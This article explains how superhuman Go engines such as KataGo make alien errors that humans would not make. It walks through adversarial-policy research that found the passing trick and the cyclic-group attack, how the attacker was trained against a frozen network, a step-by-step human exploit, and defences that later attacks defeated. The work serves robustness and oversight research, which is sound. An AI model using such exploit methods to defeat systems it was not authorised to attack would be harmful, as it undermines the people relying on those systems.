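# Superhuman systems with alien failure modes and what they mean for human oversight

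## How game engines choose moves and what counts as an error

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Chess programs kept improving for two decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 Go programs had also passed the best human players. These engines are superhuman in the limited sense that they beat the best humans on average over ordinary play, but they can still make terrible moves in unusual positions. Some of those moves are alien errors, meaning errors of a kind that competent humans do not make. For example, strong Go engines misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop, and a human player who knows this can exploit it to beat them.

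It matters whether a person could catch such an error wherever a human checks a machine's output and can reject or correct it. Board games suit this question because their rules are fixed and their results are objective. In some positions, a computer can prove which move is best. Researchers can then describe a player's error profile: which errors the player makes, how often, how badly, in what situations and with what confidence.

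### Networks, search and self-play

Most strong Go engines follow the design of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its use in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which takes a board position as input and gives two outputs. The policy output is a probability for every legal move, which serves as a first guess at the moves worth considering. The value output is the expected result of the game, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). People often speak of a policy network and a value network, but in AlphaZero both are parts of a single network.

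The engine plays much better if it searches before moving than if it simply plays the move with the highest policy probability. The search repeatedly starts from the current position and follows one line of possible moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the engine adds the result to a running average for every move along the path. The number of positions examined this way before the engine moves is its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

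Which way a walk goes depends on a formula. In KataGo, a free Go engine that its author describes in Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, each step takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

where $V(c)$ is the average value found so far behind the move, $P(c)$ its policy probability, $N(c)$ the number of walks that have already gone through it, and $N$ the number through all the candidate moves together. Suppose there are two candidates and the search has made 100 walks. Move A has a policy probability of 0.60, 99 walks and an average value of 0.55. Move B has a probability of 0.02, one walk and a value of 0.40. A comes to 0.55 + 0.066 and B to 0.40 + 0.11, so the next walk goes through A. If the values stay as they are, B gets its second look after roughly 300 walks. A strong move that the policy network rates as implausible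 can therefore go almost unexamined for a long time.

Search makes engines much stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the best KataGo network of the time was comparable without search to a top-100 European player, and much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 search visits per move.

The network starts with random parameters and learns from self-play, that is, from games of the engine against itself:

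1. The engine plays a game against itself, with a search before every move.
2. It stores, for each position, the share of visits that the search gave to each move ($\pi$) and the final result of the game ($z$).
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that the policy output $p$ moves closer to $\pi$ and the value output $v$ moves closer to $z$.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

In AlphaZero, step 3 minimises $(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from what the search found, and the third keeps the parameters $\theta$ from growing too large. The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes the network as learning from a stronger version of itself. AlphaZero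 overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

The policy output learns better than the value output because every searched move gives it detailed feedback, while the value output gets, in Wu's words, "only one noisy binary result per entire game". Wu therefore trained KataGo to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well, so that a misjudged corner produces a correction for that corner. The engine also learns only from positions that arise in its own games, so Wu mixed in unusual openings and random side moves to widen the range. Knowledge of one game does not carry over to another. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, even though the same procedure can train a network for either game.

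Stockfish relies far more on searching many positions. Its alpha-beta search assumes that each side picks its best move and skips any branch that provably cannot change the decision. In 2017 it examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand, and scored each with a formula that people had written and tuned. A small neural network has since replaced the formula. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, only parts of this network need updating after a typical move, which keeps it fast on ordinary processors. Stockfish 18's developers report that it searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware and plays above any human's level even on old machines. The two families of engine have nevertheless grown closer. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored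 by a network from Leela, a self-play engine of the AlphaZero type.

### The rules of Go in brief

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

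A single white stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, the empty points above, below, left and right of it. Once Black has stones above, left and right, only one liberty remains, a state that players call atari. If it is Black's turn, Black can play below and remove the white stone. If it is White's turn, White can play below instead. The two white stones then form one group with three liberties (to the left of the new stone, to its right and beneath it), and White has escaped for the moment.

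An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with one eye can still die if the opponent fills all its outside liberties and then plays in the eye, its last liberty. Two eyes make a group safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once, and a stone in just one of them would have no liberties and capture nothing. A group that has two eyes, or can surely make them, is alive. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. When two opposing groups lack eyes and each can survive only by capturing the other, the group with more liberties usually wins the race.

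A false eye looks enclosed, but the stones around it are not all connected, so the opponent can capture some of them or force the owner to fill the eye. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four corner points around it. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that form a loop.

At the end of the game, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White moves second and receives komi, a compensation of typically 7.5 points. If the players differ in strength, the weaker one can take Black and start with handicap stones, which are free extra moves.

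### What counts as an error

Every position in chess or Go has a definite value, even if nobody knows it. This minimax value, or game-theoretic value, is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines an error as a move that worsens this value for the player who makes it, such as one that turns a forced win into a draw or a drawn position into a lost one. No move can raise the value, since it already assumes the best move. Nobody can make an error in a lost position, because the value is already as low as it can go.

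The true value of a position is hard to determine. For chess positions with few pieces, computers have worked backward from finished games and stored the outcome of every position in an endgame tablebase. Anderson and colleagues used a six-piece tablebase to label 24.6 million decisions by online players and 880,000 from top tournaments without relying on anyone's judgement. But perfect play is known only for small boards or positions with few pieces. Seven-piece tablebases already take more than a hundred terabytes, and in Go, Wu believes that the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5×5 or possibly 5×6. The measure is also coarse, because a tablebase rates two drawing moves the same even if one sets the opponent a problem that most people fail and the other leads to an easy draw.

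For everything else, researchers usually turn to a stronger engine. In Go, *The cost of passing* (2022) measures a move's effect as the difference between the engine's estimates of the final score before and after the move. This method works for any position, but its results are uncertain. Estimates vary from one search to the next, and an engine may rate one chess move above another when both lead to the same result. Anderson and colleagues therefore declined to use engine scores as ground truth, since the labels would mix the player's mistakes with the engine's peculiarities. Wu makes a similar point about 9×9 Go, where KataGo often gives a win rate of about 70 per cent, although the evaluation would be exact if the position were solved. Worse, the judging engine may have the same blind spot as the player. Two engines with similar training could both mistake a dead group for a living one,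 and the comparison would then show no error.

The rules of the game determine its result, so no one has to judge who won. A player who loses from a position that was not lost has made at least one error. The result does not show which move was the error, and the winner may have made several errors that the loser failed to exploit.

Go has a further complication, because a game has a margin as well as a winner. AlphaGo and most of its descendants maximise the chance of winning, and to such an engine all won final positions are equal, as Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, point out. The effect begins well before the end. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, model the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the lead, in simplified form

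$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\cdot\,\text{lead}}}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how settled the game is. With $\beta = 1$, a move that turns a one-point lead into a one-point deficit cuts the chance of winning from 73 to 27 per cent. A move that shrinks a ten-point lead to eight also costs two points, and it lowers the chance of winning by about 0.03 of a percentage point. The engine has next to no reason to avoid it.

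Morandin and colleagues measured this habit of wasting points in won games on 9×9 boards. Leela Zero, a public re-creation of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, won all 200 games against a weak version of their own engine, SAI. The strongest SAI, with settings that favour points, won 194 of 200 against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs then scored twenty won games from each engine without knowing which was which. Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0, and the amateurs found suboptimal moves by the winner in nine of Leela Zero's games and two of SAI's. Wasting a point in a game that stays won is an error if a position's value is the score, but not if its value is a win or a loss. By the win-or-loss standard, Leela Zero had the better record. Anyone who checks an engine's moves by eye should expect false alarms, because a good player can easily see wasted points even when they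 don't affect the result the engine plays for.

Rewarding the margin directly creates another problem. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), an earlier paper on the same engine, explains that a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. A 10 per cent chance of winning by 60 points and a 90 per cent chance of losing by 5 average out at +1.5, which is more than a sure half-point but a far worse gamble for anyone who needs to win. When Pasqualini and colleagues trained an engine on score alone, it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In several of them it was roughly even, then played for more points and collapsed. KataGo compromises by giving winning the most weight and adding a small bonus for the margin that levels off.

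### Average strength and worst-case strength

Ratings measure average strength. In chess's Elo system, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ per game on average, or about 0.91 for a lead of 400. A rating summarizes results against the opponents a player happened to meet. It sets no limit on how badly the player might do against someone who has studied its weaknesses.

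Exploitability measures this worst case. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the value of the game, $v^*$, which a perfect player can secure against anyone. For a player with strategy $\pi$, let $b(\pi)$ be the best response, the opposing strategy that does most damage to it. The shortfall is

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

or, from the other side of the board, how much a best-responding opponent gains over the value of the game. (Their full measure averages this over both players' strategies.)

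Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the two kinds of strength can differ. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. A player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. But against 100 opponents, of whom 90 always play scissors, five rock and five paper, the rock player wins 90 matches, ties five and loses five. The random player, though perfect in the worst case, would only break even on average against the same opponents.

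Rock-paper-scissors also has no best fixed choice, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Such relations are called non-transitive, and a single scale of strength cannot represent them. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next. The strategies in such cycles are weak, though, and they hypothesize that cycles dwindle as players approach the top. Data from xiangqi (Chinese chess) fit this hypothesis. In over 10,000 games from an online platform, *JiangJun* (2023) found the most cycles among mid-level players and fewer among weaker and stronger players.

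Wang and colleagues found a cycle at the top anyway. They trained an adversarial policy, a player that learns to exploit one opponent's weaknesses rather than to play well in general. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo beats human professionals, yet a human amateur beat the adversarial policy. This is consistent with the xiangqi data, which come from people trying to play well against all comers. A strategy that fails against almost everybody except one engine would not turn up there. It need not turn up in self-play either. Idealised forms of self-play provably arrive at an unexploitable strategy, but in practice the engine's opponent is a copy with the same weaknesses, and a weakness that neither side attacks does not affect the results.

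Exploitability is awkward to use in chess and Go because nobody can compute a best response in games of that size. Timbers and colleagues also observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They propose measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts winning. In Go, their attacker learned to beat a replica of AlphaZero at every search setting they tried, but took significantly longer when the replica searched more. In chess, it beat an early version of the engine and failed against later ones. They attribute the failure to the attacker never winning a game it could learn from, so the failure is weak evidence that the later versions were sound.

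The Go exploit relied on how the board is scored once both players pass and the game ends. Computer rules generally count every stone left on the board as alive, whereas human players would remove the dead stones and award the game to AlphaZero. The attacker steered towards an almost full board on which passing lost under the computer rules. AlphaZero's policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search barely explored it until the last moment, and the value network then rated the resulting position a certain win. In one instance, a longer search lowered the estimate to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a win, but by then the search had visited the pass so many times that the engine played it anyway.

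## How Go engines misjudge groups that form a loop

Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo by exploiting a quirk in how computers score the board, a weakness much like the one that undid the AlphaZero replica. They fixed it with a simple rule about passing, then trained a second attacker against the repaired engine. This one won in a way that would also count under human rules. It led KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a loop around other stones, and captured the whole loop while KataGo still estimated that it was almost certain to win.

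### How the attacker learned

The attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage is that it can enter any position into a copy of KataGo's network and read the outputs, though it cannot see the parameters. Anyone who downloads a free engine has at least this much access. KataGo's network is fixed throughout, so it does not learn from its defeats.

The training resembles self-play, except that the opponent is a frozen KataGo and the attacker learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo. During search, a self-play engine predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy. The attacker uses its own network for its own moves but draws each reply from KataGo's policy output. If KataGo is likely to answer a threat with a blunder, the blunder appears in the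 attacker's search, and the attacker can choose moves that exploit it.

This prediction of KataGo's replies is exact only if KataGo plays without search. Running KataGo's full search to predict each reply would be more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An attacker with 600 visits per move, facing a KataGo with 4,096, would need up to 2.5 million evaluations for a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly predicted replies without search.

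An attacker that starts with random parameters would lose every game against a full-strength KataGo and have no wins to learn from, as happened to the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues. Wang and colleagues avoided this with a curriculum. The attacker first played early, weak networks from KataGo's published training history and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, requiring a 75 per cent win rate at each step. The attacker also shared KataGo's extra training targets, which helped because it could learn from who owned each point at the end of a game, even one it lost.

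### The passing trick

The first attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and scatters a few stones in KataGo's area. Then it passes. KataGo, far ahead by ordinary scoring, passes too, and the game ends. KataGo's computer rules remove stones only where capture is guaranteed, and they award an empty region to a player only if it borders no opposing stones. The stray stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, and the attacker wins with the points from its corner.

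This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last stone, its network typically predicted a win by about 135 points, although KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86. The attacker's network predicted the final scores of these games to within about two points, so a network of this type can evidently learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network went wrong because its self-play games had looked so different.

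*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) recounts that some Go players dismissed the trick as not a "real" exploit because it works only under computer rules, though KataGo had trained on those rules most. Others suspected that KataGo had passed because of optional settings that make it behave more like a human opponent, but those settings were off. Still, the sceptics had a point. KataGo was right about who would win if play went on, so its loss reveals little about how well it judges which stones live and which die. The trick also stopped working once KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move.

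The repair forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside territory that is already completely safe. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength in ordinary games, but it created a new weakness. In a standoff that Go players call seki, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so both sides should leave it alone. A player who is forbidden to pass eventually has to move there. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the repaired engine, and it learned to set up these standoffs. That attacker lost to the unrepaired engine.

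### How the loop attack emerged

Adam Gleave, one of the project's leaders, recalls in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* on the forum LessWrong that the team nearly cancelled the second training run because it doubted that its method could beat the repaired KataGo. It let the run continue because some processors were idle, and a few days later the win rate jumped. If the team had cancelled the run, the attack would have failed and the repaired KataGo would have looked sound.

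Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur (6 dan), reviewed sample games from each stage of training. The early wins showed no consistent plan and mostly exploited weak networks that miscounted liberties. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was giving up most of the board so that KataGo's stones joined into one huge group with few liberties. It surrounded this group with single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and lost the whole group on the next move. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Loops became the main method around 270 million steps, but the attacker didn't build them well enough to beat KataGo with search until near 500 million.

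### One game, move by move

On the project's *Game analysis* page, Pelrine comments on a typical game in which KataGo plays Black at 1,600 visits per move. The attacker, White, opens so badly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. A strong human in Black's place would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White starts a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement, this group is dead. Elsewhere White stays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that it can ignore moves there.

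From move 74, White uses the stones that looked dead to help encircle the Black stones around them. Over more than a hundred moves, White closes in from outside, and Black's stones join into a closed ring. Such a ring has little room for eyes. Unless it breaks out or captures something, its survival depends on a race of liberties against the White groups inside and outside it, and White is filling the ring's liberties one at a time.

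Black could have saved the ring at any point before White's move 189 and still won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought the saving moves were simple enough that someone who had played for a few months might have found one. The game went on for 109 moves after move 189, and Black lost by 83.5 points.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave no useful warning in games like this one. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. By then the ring may have been beyond rescue for a long time. In some games the estimate swung wildly instead. In another analysed game, where KataGo played with 4,096 visits, its estimate was 91 per cent at move 248, under 1 per cent at move 250 and over 99 per cent at move 254. The estimate then fell below 1 per cent, returned to 99 and fell below 1 again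 before KataGo lost the ring at move 273. The swings came during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and must make a threat elsewhere before each recapture. The attacker's estimates in the same games changed slowly and were less confident.

An overseer who checked the game only when the engine was unsure would have skipped the moves that mattered. Looking at the board would have given them a good chance of noticing the danger, because the ring and its shrinking liberties are visible there.

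### Results at different search settings

The table shows how often the finished attacker won when it used 600 visits per move. "Repaired" means that KataGo had the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search, repaired | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, repaired | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, original | 50 | 82% |
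| 10 million visits, original | 50 | 72% |

The figures for the original KataGo rule out the repair as the cause. The last two rows are based on few games, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be remarkable, because a single move at that setting takes over an hour on high-end home hardware.

Training this attacker took 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo, and much of that went on running KataGo's own searches in the later stages. A version trained with about half that computing power already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attack therefore took less computing power than building a rival engine would, but still a substantial amount.

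Search looks ahead, but it corrects the network only when a line of moves reaches the capture. A line that stops earlier ends with the ring still on the board, and the network again rates the ring as safe. Pelrine picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had its last chance to win, and the team gave KataGo more search in each. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. It ranked a winning move first in five at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000.

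The attacker partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. Against a KataGo with relatively little search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it, compared with 8.4 moves against a KataGo with 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits for the decisive move. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search therefore makes the error rarer, but no realistic amount removes it.

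### Other engines and human attackers

The attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's lead authors, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In a month on the KGS Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ended up at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

The attacker also did much worse against engines it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, an engine that had beaten top professionals 20–0. These win rates may understate how much the two engines share KataGo's weakness, because the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies while it played them. It won its games with the same loop attack. Even 3.5 per cent is high for an attacker at novice level, which would be expected to win no games. A player who beat the world's top-ranked human that often would belong in the world's top 250,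 as one of the paper's authors points out in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on LessWrong.

Wu tested the other engines more directly by entering loop positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all of them misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo does. The low win rates seem to reflect the attacker's technique. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, Wu describes the attacker as overfitted to KataGo. It relies on sequences that KataGo in particular will not disturb, and even after reaching a won position it often blunders the win away several times before taking it, since KataGo fails to punish the blunders. A different engine with the same weakness may happen to choose another move and escape without detecting the danger.

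Human attackers, by Wu's observation, play the other way round. They are worse at steering a particular engine into a loop, because they have not memorised its habits. Once the loop is doomed, though, they close off every way out. Pelrine learned the method from the attacker's game records and then played without computer help. The results are on the project's *Human games* page:

- Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest one available on KGS at the time. In the remaining game Pelrine captured the loop as well, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.
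- Pelrine beat the same bot after giving it nine handicap stones. A top professional with that head start would practically never lose to anyone.
- Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, far above human strength, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reduces the method to a few steps. The player makes a small group inside the engine's area with barely enough room to live, lets the engine surround it, and loosely surrounds the engine's encircling stones. The player then starts filling the liberties of those encircling stones, even if the race looks hopeless on a normal count. The engine tends to play elsewhere, often making slack moves as if it were far ahead. The method still requires a strong player, because the attacker must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Others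 have since used it against more engines, including the Chinese program FineArt.

The loop attack exploits an alien error, but a person can understand the error once somebody has pointed it out, and can learn to carry out the attack. The attack can be explained in a paragraph and works from many different positions. By contrast, neural networks that classify images can fail on tiny changes to an image that mean nothing to a person.

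### Why the network errs

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer computes new values for every point of the board from the previous layer's values at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information travels one point per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. He suggests that such a network could easily learn to count a group's liberties by passing subtotals along its stones. For example, if the count from the east of a stone is three liberties and the stone has one of its own, a subtotal of four passes to its neighbour on the west.

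In symbols, if $\ell(s)$ is the number of liberties next to stone $s$, the subtotal that $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$ is

$$m_{s\to t} = \ell(s) + \sum_{u\neq t} m_{u\to s}$$

where $u$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $s$. On a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, every subtotal starts at a dead end, and each stone can add up what it receives to get the right answer (provided no two stones share a liberty, a complication that needs a separate correction). A loop has no dead end. The subtotals keep going round, and each lap adds the same liberties again.

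Suppose a ring of 20 stones has five liberties in all. After 20 steps, the subtotals in both directions have gone all the way round, and each includes all five liberties. A stone with no liberty of its own adds the two subtotals and gets 10. After another lap, it gets 20. If the enemy group in the race has eight liberties, the ring is losing, but the count puts it comfortably ahead. The same method can also count one eye as two.

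The correct method takes extra memory because it has to track which liberties it has already counted. Training reinforces this method only if loops matter often enough, and Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case makes the Go news every few years. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, but a few layers are enough to process a whole one.

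A shape called the two-headed dragon shows why the rule of thumb for false eyes fails on loops. It consists of two chains of stones that meet only at two false eyes and together enclose an enemy group. Both eyes are worthless by the rule of thumb. But each chain borders both of them, so when the opponent plays into one eye, each chain still has a liberty in the other, and the group lives. Someone applying the rule of thumb would therefore judge a living loop dead. The attack exploits the opposite error, in which the runaway count would make a dead loop seem alive.

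Wu says in the Go Magic interview that the dragon can trick humans too at first, but that they usually grasp the idea quickly once someone explains it, whereas a network needs a great many examples. Engine developers had known for some years that these shapes confused their networks, as Wu wrote in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, but nobody had shown that an opponent could create them in game after game.

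The evidence for this account is uneven, and it is strongest for the claim that the loop itself causes the misjudgement. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* at first doubted this, because KataGo handles other problems with enclosed groups and interior liberties. Wu responded by editing positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a loop but the inner group stayed surrounded. In many positions the misjudgement went away, whether the liberties lay inside or outside the ring. Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop without changing any group's liberties or fate, and altered the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still rated the two boards very differently.

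There is also good evidence that the network misjudges loops partly because they are rare in its training games. After Wu started a fraction of a per cent of self-play games from loop positions, the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

The counting rule is conjecture, and nobody has traced such a count inside the network. Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the general explanation, a convolutional network with too few examples, but described the specific rule as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". The role of convolution now looks doubtful, too. Gleave reports in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* that networks whose layers cover a wider neighbourhood did no better, although the team had trained them on old KataGo games, which makes the comparison less reliable. The project then built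 an engine around a vision transformer, a network in which all parts of the board can exchange information in a single layer. It came close to superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, according to the project's *Vision transformer* page, and the original loop attack still worked against it. Slow, local message-passing may describe what KataGo does, but it can't be the only cause of this error.

Wang and colleagues also examined KataGo's network. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The team compared the activations for pairs of nearly identical boards, only one of which contained a complete loop. In layer 26, out of roughly 40, two or three channels differed across the entire board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels differed in three different pairs, though less strongly when the loop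 was safe. As a control, the team made a similar small edit to a board whose loop was already broken, and the channels showed no such difference. These channels also changed when KataGo trained on loop positions.

Some channels in layer 26 therefore respond to loops, but it is unclear whether they cause the misjudgement. The network that had trained on loops began to diverge from the older one at around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may show the effects of an error that begins elsewhere. They suggest intervening on these channels next. If switching them off made KataGo judge loops correctly, that would be much stronger evidence that they cause the error than the difference in activations is.

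### Does "superhuman" still fit?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the best engines are not superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat them. An earlier title went further and called Go "un-solved", which commenters rejected because a solved game is one whose perfect play is known, and nobody had claimed that for Go.

A more serious objection in the comments was that Pelrine had not really beaten KataGo unaided. The strategy came from a training run that queried a copy of KataGo millions of times, and with that kind of access to a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, one might find ways to beat Carlsen too. The essayist answered that players have always prepared with computers, friends and books, and that we still credit the win to the person at the board. The essayist also expected that only another elite player could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play.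 The second point seems stronger, because exploiting KataGo's error takes so little knowledge of Go that a novice-level program can win with it.

Gleave and colleagues treat average and worst-case performance separately, and doing so resolves most of the dispute over whether KataGo is superhuman. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at about 128 visits per move and is over 600 rating points above the top-ranked player at 512 visits. Those estimates combine results against many opponents and assume that strength is transitive, which is false for the loop attacker. They still predict results well against anyone who just tries to play well, and KataGo is superhuman in that sense.

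The objection still has some force, because an engine's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose an engine wins 99 per cent of its games against people who don't know the trick and 10 per cent against strong players who do. It loses more than half its games once about 55 per cent of its opponents know the trick. Human professionals are less exposed, because they would notice after a loss or two and adjust. A frozen network loses the same way every time, and even retraining has so far only reduced the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new versions of the loop attack beat them all.

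## Attempts to remove the weakness

Such a flaw should be easy to repair in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, the engine is stronger than it needs to be, and learning to defend loops need not weaken its play in other positions. People can also describe the flaw well enough to teach a novice how to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues chose the problem for these reasons. They examined one defence that Wu had already built into KataGo, developed two of their own, and trained new attackers against all three.

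### What would count as robust

The most important standard for human oversight is human robustness, which requires that the engine never make a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. A system fails this standard if a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can defeat a loop attack by accident, but they drop the habit once they understand that the stones could never escape.

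The definition lets an all-knowing observer choose when the person takes over. This favors the person, since a real overseer would have to notice those moments unaided. An engine that fails has made an error that a person could have corrected if shown the position, but might not have noticed alone.

Two further standards measure robustness in terms of computing power. Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of its games. Nobody can establish this minimum, so each successful attack only sets an upper limit on it. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the engine's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare the search the engine needs to overcome an attacker with the search it needs to overcome a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. If the attacker requires more,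 search is a poor remedy. None of the defended engines passed this test against its strongest attackers.

The table gives the main results. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the engine.

| Defended engine | Attacker | Engine's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
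| Seeded, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81% | 5% |
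| Nine rounds | Fresh | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Starting games from loop positions

KataGo's training already included some games that started from positions supplied by people, to cover positions that self-play rarely reaches. This method had fixed an earlier weakness in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. In December 2022, Wu added loop positions modelled on the attack, at first in 0.08 per cent of self-play games. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players online found other loops that KataGo misjudged.

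The original attacker stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's December 2023 network had received over three times as much of the seeded training as the May network, but an attacker that Tseng and colleagues retrained against it won 65 per cent of its games.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack as well, and the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3 per cent against the May 2024 network. But a new attacker then beat that network in 56 per cent of games, even at 65,536 visits. Training the new attacker from the May 2023 one took the equivalent of 293 more days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training by then.

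The attacks changed as the defence did. The attack that beat the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, which suggests that the seeded positions had closed off many alternatives. The next attack made a larger, oblong ring. To a human player these are the same trick, and the answer to both is to capture the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

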